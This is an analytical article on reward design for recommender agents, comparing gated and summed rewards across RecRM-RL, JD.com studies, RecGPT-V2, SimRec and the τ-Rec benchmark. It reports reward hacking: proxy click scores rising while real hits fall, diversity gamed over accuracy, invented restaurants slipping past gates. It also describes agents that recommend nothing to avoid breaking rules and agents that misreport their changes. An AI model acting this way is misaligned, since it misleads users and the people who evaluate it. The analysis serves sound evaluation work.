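The formula also has no obvious way to reward an agent for saying that nothing fits. An answer without items would presumably have a relevance of 0 and earn nothing, the same as an invented restaurant. Suggesting the place without parking would earn more, which is the right incentive only if the users would accept a compromise and don't need to park.

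### The cost of imperfect gates

Suppose each of the two gates wrongly fails 20% of sound answers, and their errors are independent. A sound answer then passes both gates with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36% of sound answers get no reward. If both gates failed the same sound answers, only 20% would get no reward.

Such errors also affect the other answers in the group. For example, if four sound answers have rewards of 0.73, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68, GRPO's normalization gives them advantages from +1.20 for the best to −1.20 for the worst. If a gate wrongly fails the second answer, its advantage drops to −1.50, and the other three get between +0.43 and +0.57. Training then reinforces the weakest answer almost as strongly as the best one.

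Missed errors matter as well. If Meituan's factual model flags a third of sound answers and misses a quarter of faulty ones, as its accuracy roughly suggests, and the instruction gate is perfect, the three lunch answers would earn the following on average:

| Answer | Perfect factual gate | Imperfect factual gate |
|---|---|---|
| Real restaurant with parking | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Real restaurant without parking | 0.20 | 0.13 |
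| Invented restaurant | 0 | 0.24 |

The invented restaurant now scores higher than the real one without parking. To prevent this, the gate would have to catch about 86% of such inventions. It may well do so, since a restaurant missing from the tools' output is easier to spot than a wrong price. But the example shows that a strict formula may not deter invention, because an answer the gate misses still gets all the reward the other models give it.

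### What the 19% measures

Zeng and colleagues tested RecRM-RL by adding rewards to a baseline one at a time: instruction following, relevance, user behaviour and finally factual consistency. The behaviour score improved by 19% in total. Adding relevance accounted for 7.8%, and the behaviour reward itself brought only a small further gain.

The paper doesn't specify whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases. From a baseline of 50%, a gain of 19 points would give 69%, while a relative gain of 19% would give 59.5%. The figure's caption describes the measure only as the accuracy of user behaviour prediction.

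The 7.8% gain from the relevance reward depends on the order in which the researchers added the rewards, and they used only one order. Relevant restaurants are also more likely to get clicks, so the relevance and behaviour rewards partly train the agent to do the same thing, and the overlap counts toward whichever reward is added first. The behaviour reward might have produced the larger gain if it had been added before relevance. Removing each reward in turn from the full set would show how much the agent's performance drops without it.

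The experiment also didn't include a run with the behaviour reward alone, and the paper doesn't explain which reward the baseline used. The results therefore can't show whether the combined reward beats a reward for user response, a comparison a developer would want before building four extra models. The main text reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the scores vary by chance.

Zeng and colleagues added the factual reward last in their experiment, although it is the second gate in the formula. Until then, the agent's main deterrent against inventing restaurants was the instruction reward, which misses many factual errors. The paper reports only how adding the factual reward changed the behaviour score, not whether the agent then invented fewer restaurants, which would be the natural test. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the instruction and factual rewards help by steering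 training away from illogical answers. That would explain faster learning, but we still don't know how many false claims remain in the trained agent's answers. They also did not run a live test to find out whether users noticed any.

### Who decides what users would have done?

No user has seen a newly trained agent's answers, so the evaluation needs a substitute for user feedback, and the paper doesn't name a separate model for this. If the researchers used their own behaviour model, the same model both rewarded and scored the agent in the last two runs. They may instead have checked whether the agent's list contained the item the user chose in the logs, which is how the paper defines a successful prediction when it trains the behaviour model. That check would be more independent, but it would count a better restaurant as a failure if the user had never been shown it. In both cases, the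 7.8% gain from relevance is less suspect than the later gains, because the agent had not yet been trained on the behaviour reward.

An experiment at the Chinese retailer JD.com shows how far a model's click predictions can diverge from what users do. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender that generates product codes. It isn't an agent and calls no tools. The reward came from a click model already used on the site, with an AUC of about 76%, somewhat lower than the AUC of Meituan's behaviour model.

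| Training | Click model's score, top 10 | User's actual choice in the top 10 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating past choices | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Then GRPO on the click model | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and imitation together | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

Training on the click model alone raised that model's score, but the recommender became worse at finding what users chose and much more likely to produce invalid output. Combining GRPO with imitation raised the click score by 21% but left the real hit rate almost unchanged. In a live test, this version did not significantly change page views, click-through rate or time spent. A 19% gain in predicted behaviour could therefore come with almost no change in real behaviour.

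Xu and colleagues then applied the gate to training examples instead of answers. Their method, AdaGRPO, uses the click model only for examples where the recommender is unsure and the click model ranks the user's real choice high and unrelated products low. For all other examples, the recommender learns by imitation alone. This raised the hit rate to 11.63%, with a hallucination rate of 0.27%. In a separate live test, AdaGRPO raised click-through rate by 0.27% and page views by 0.43%, which are small but statistically significant gains. The two live tests ran in different weeks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

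### The same scores, summed or gated

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) offers a more direct test of the idea behind RecRM-RL. Its system predicts descriptive tags for products a user may want next, and a retrieval system then finds matching items. Training used four scores:

- Accuracy is the share of the product categories the user went on to choose that the tags cover.
- Alignment is a reward model's rating of how well the tags meet human standards.
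- Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the tags.
- Length gives full marks to tags of 6 to 11 words and less to others.

One version of the reward added the scores for accuracy, alignment, diversity and length. The other used the accuracy score, but set the reward to zero unless the other three scores all reached their thresholds. The researchers measured how often 30 predicted tags matched a category the user chose.

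| Training | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 29.20% |
| Then GRPO on the sum | 27.38% |
| Then GRPO on gated accuracy | 32.60% |

Training on the summed reward made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Late in training, diversity kept rising while accuracy fell, because varied tags are easier to produce than correct ones. With gates, diversity beyond the threshold did not increase the reward, so the model could only raise its reward by becoming more accurate. Unlike Meituan's behaviour score, the hit rate here depends on what users chose, and another model only translates tags into categories.

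The result favours gates over this particular sum, but different weights might have narrowed the gap, and the report gives no repeated runs. Without a run trained on accuracy alone, we also can't tell whether the gates improved the model's predictions or only harmed them less than the sum did.

### Other recommender agents with several rewards

*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shopping agent that is rewarded for its tool use as well as its recommendations. It can search, inspect a product, look up the user's preferences, ask a question or recommend something. A language model plays the user and explains what is wrong with a rejected item. The reward adds points for recommending the right product, retrieving it in a search, using each type of tool validly at least once, and giving the recommendation in the right format. It subtracts points for repeated queries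 and long conversations.

After training, a 4-billion-parameter agent recommended the right product for 24.1% of short queries, up from 21.2%. It also recovered from 4.3% of its wrong first recommendations, up from 1.9%. These gains are modest, and the agent still did worse than Kimi K2.6, a much larger model with no special training, which recommended the right product 40.4% of the time with the same tools.

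Zhang and colleagues did remove each reward in turn, which is the test missing for RecRM-RL. They compared the agents at training step 500.

| Agent | NDCG | Right product recommended |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 32.38% | 17.22% |
| No reward for the right product | 25.45% | 14.28% |
| No retrieval reward | 26.18% | 14.58% |
| No tool-use reward | 25.49% | 14.34% |
| Untrained agent, from the main results | 32.23% | 21.20% |

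The paper concludes that the rewards complement one another, but performance drops by almost the same amount whichever reward is missing. At this point in training, even the agent with all the rewards recommended the right product less often than the untrained one, so either the two tests differed or training had temporarily damaged the agent. In both cases, the table is weak evidence about what each reward contributes to the finished agent.

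The trained agent's success rate also depended on the simulated user. It rose from 24.1% to 26.4% when GLM-5.1 played the user in testing, and real users would differ from both simulated users.

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), another team at JD.com, based the reward on real purchases. Their agent received −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise the NDCG of the product that the user bought. A malformed answer therefore scores lower than a well-formed one that misses the product, whereas RecRM-RL gives zero both to an answer that fails a gate and to one that is completely irrelevant.

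A second training stage used shoppers' responses to the model, such as a complaint that an item exceeded their budget. The researchers showed the model each response and had it reassess every word of its earlier reply. They then trained it to write as if it had seen the response in advance. This gives the model detailed guidance without scoring each quality separately. It also uses conversations that ended without a purchase, which the first stage leaves out. However, the purchase reward does not include a check for factual accuracy.

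*RealWorldShop* (2026) does include such a check but combines it with the other scores in a sum. Its reward adds points for completing the task, matching the catalogue, meeting the user's conditions and using tools correctly, then subtracts a penalty for faults such as unsupported product claims. As with rubrics, enough points elsewhere can outweigh this penalty unless it is very large.

### τ-Rec and success on every attempt

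Meituan's gates depend on models that can be wrong. *τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, June 2026), a benchmark for recommender agents, avoids this problem by using a program to check recommendations. It has 60 tasks about 153 recent films. A simulated user might want a comedy under two hours that is suitable for children and available on a particular streaming service. The program looks up the recommended film in the catalogue and checks every condition.

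It also checks seven rules of conduct, such as not recommending a film the user has already seen and disclosing sponsored suggestions. The score is the product of the conditions score and the conduct score, and the agent succeeds only if both are perfect. In five tasks no film fits and the agent must say so, so an honest refusal earns full marks. The RecRM-RL formula doesn't obviously allow this.

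To measure reliability, Narasimhan and Narasimhan ran each task four times and calculated pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds c times out of n, its score for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of c. An agent with three successes in four attempts scores 3/4 on pass^1, 3/6 on pass^2 and 0 on pass^4. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

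| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | No recommendation | Conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum thinking | 57.1% | 35.0% | 22.9% | 0.942 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high thinking | 56.0% | 38.3% | 23.0% | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.4, medium thinking | 55.1% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.7% | 25.0% | 44.6% | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 0.920 |

The top three are too close to rank because pass^4 has a margin of error of at least 10 points. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra. If DeepSeek's failures at maximum thinking were spread evenly over all tasks, it would succeed four times in a row only about 11% of the time (0.571⁴). Its actual rate was 35.0%, so it solved some tasks reliably and nearly always failed others.

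GPT-5 mini had the best conduct score of the nine set-ups tested, yet it made no recommendation in almost half of its attempts. An agent that recommends nothing breaks few rules, so it would earn points if conduct were rewarded separately and added to the other scores. Multiplying the two scores instead removes that incentive, as it did for inactive agents in ThinkingBox.

Success also depended heavily on how the user revealed the conditions. Without its thinking mode, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 84.6% of attempts when the user stated every condition at the start, 58.6% when it had to ask about some of them, and 20.0% when the user never stated a condition and only rejected films that broke it. On average, the agents made their final recommendation after fewer than two turns, which gave the user little chance to reject anything. A reward based only on the final answer can penalize recommending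 too early, but it can't identify which question the agent should have asked.

The programs check the film and the agent's conduct, but none of the seven rules covers what the agent says about the film's plot or quality. An agent could pick a suitable film and describe it falsely, just as a ThinkingBox agent can change the right record but misreport the change.
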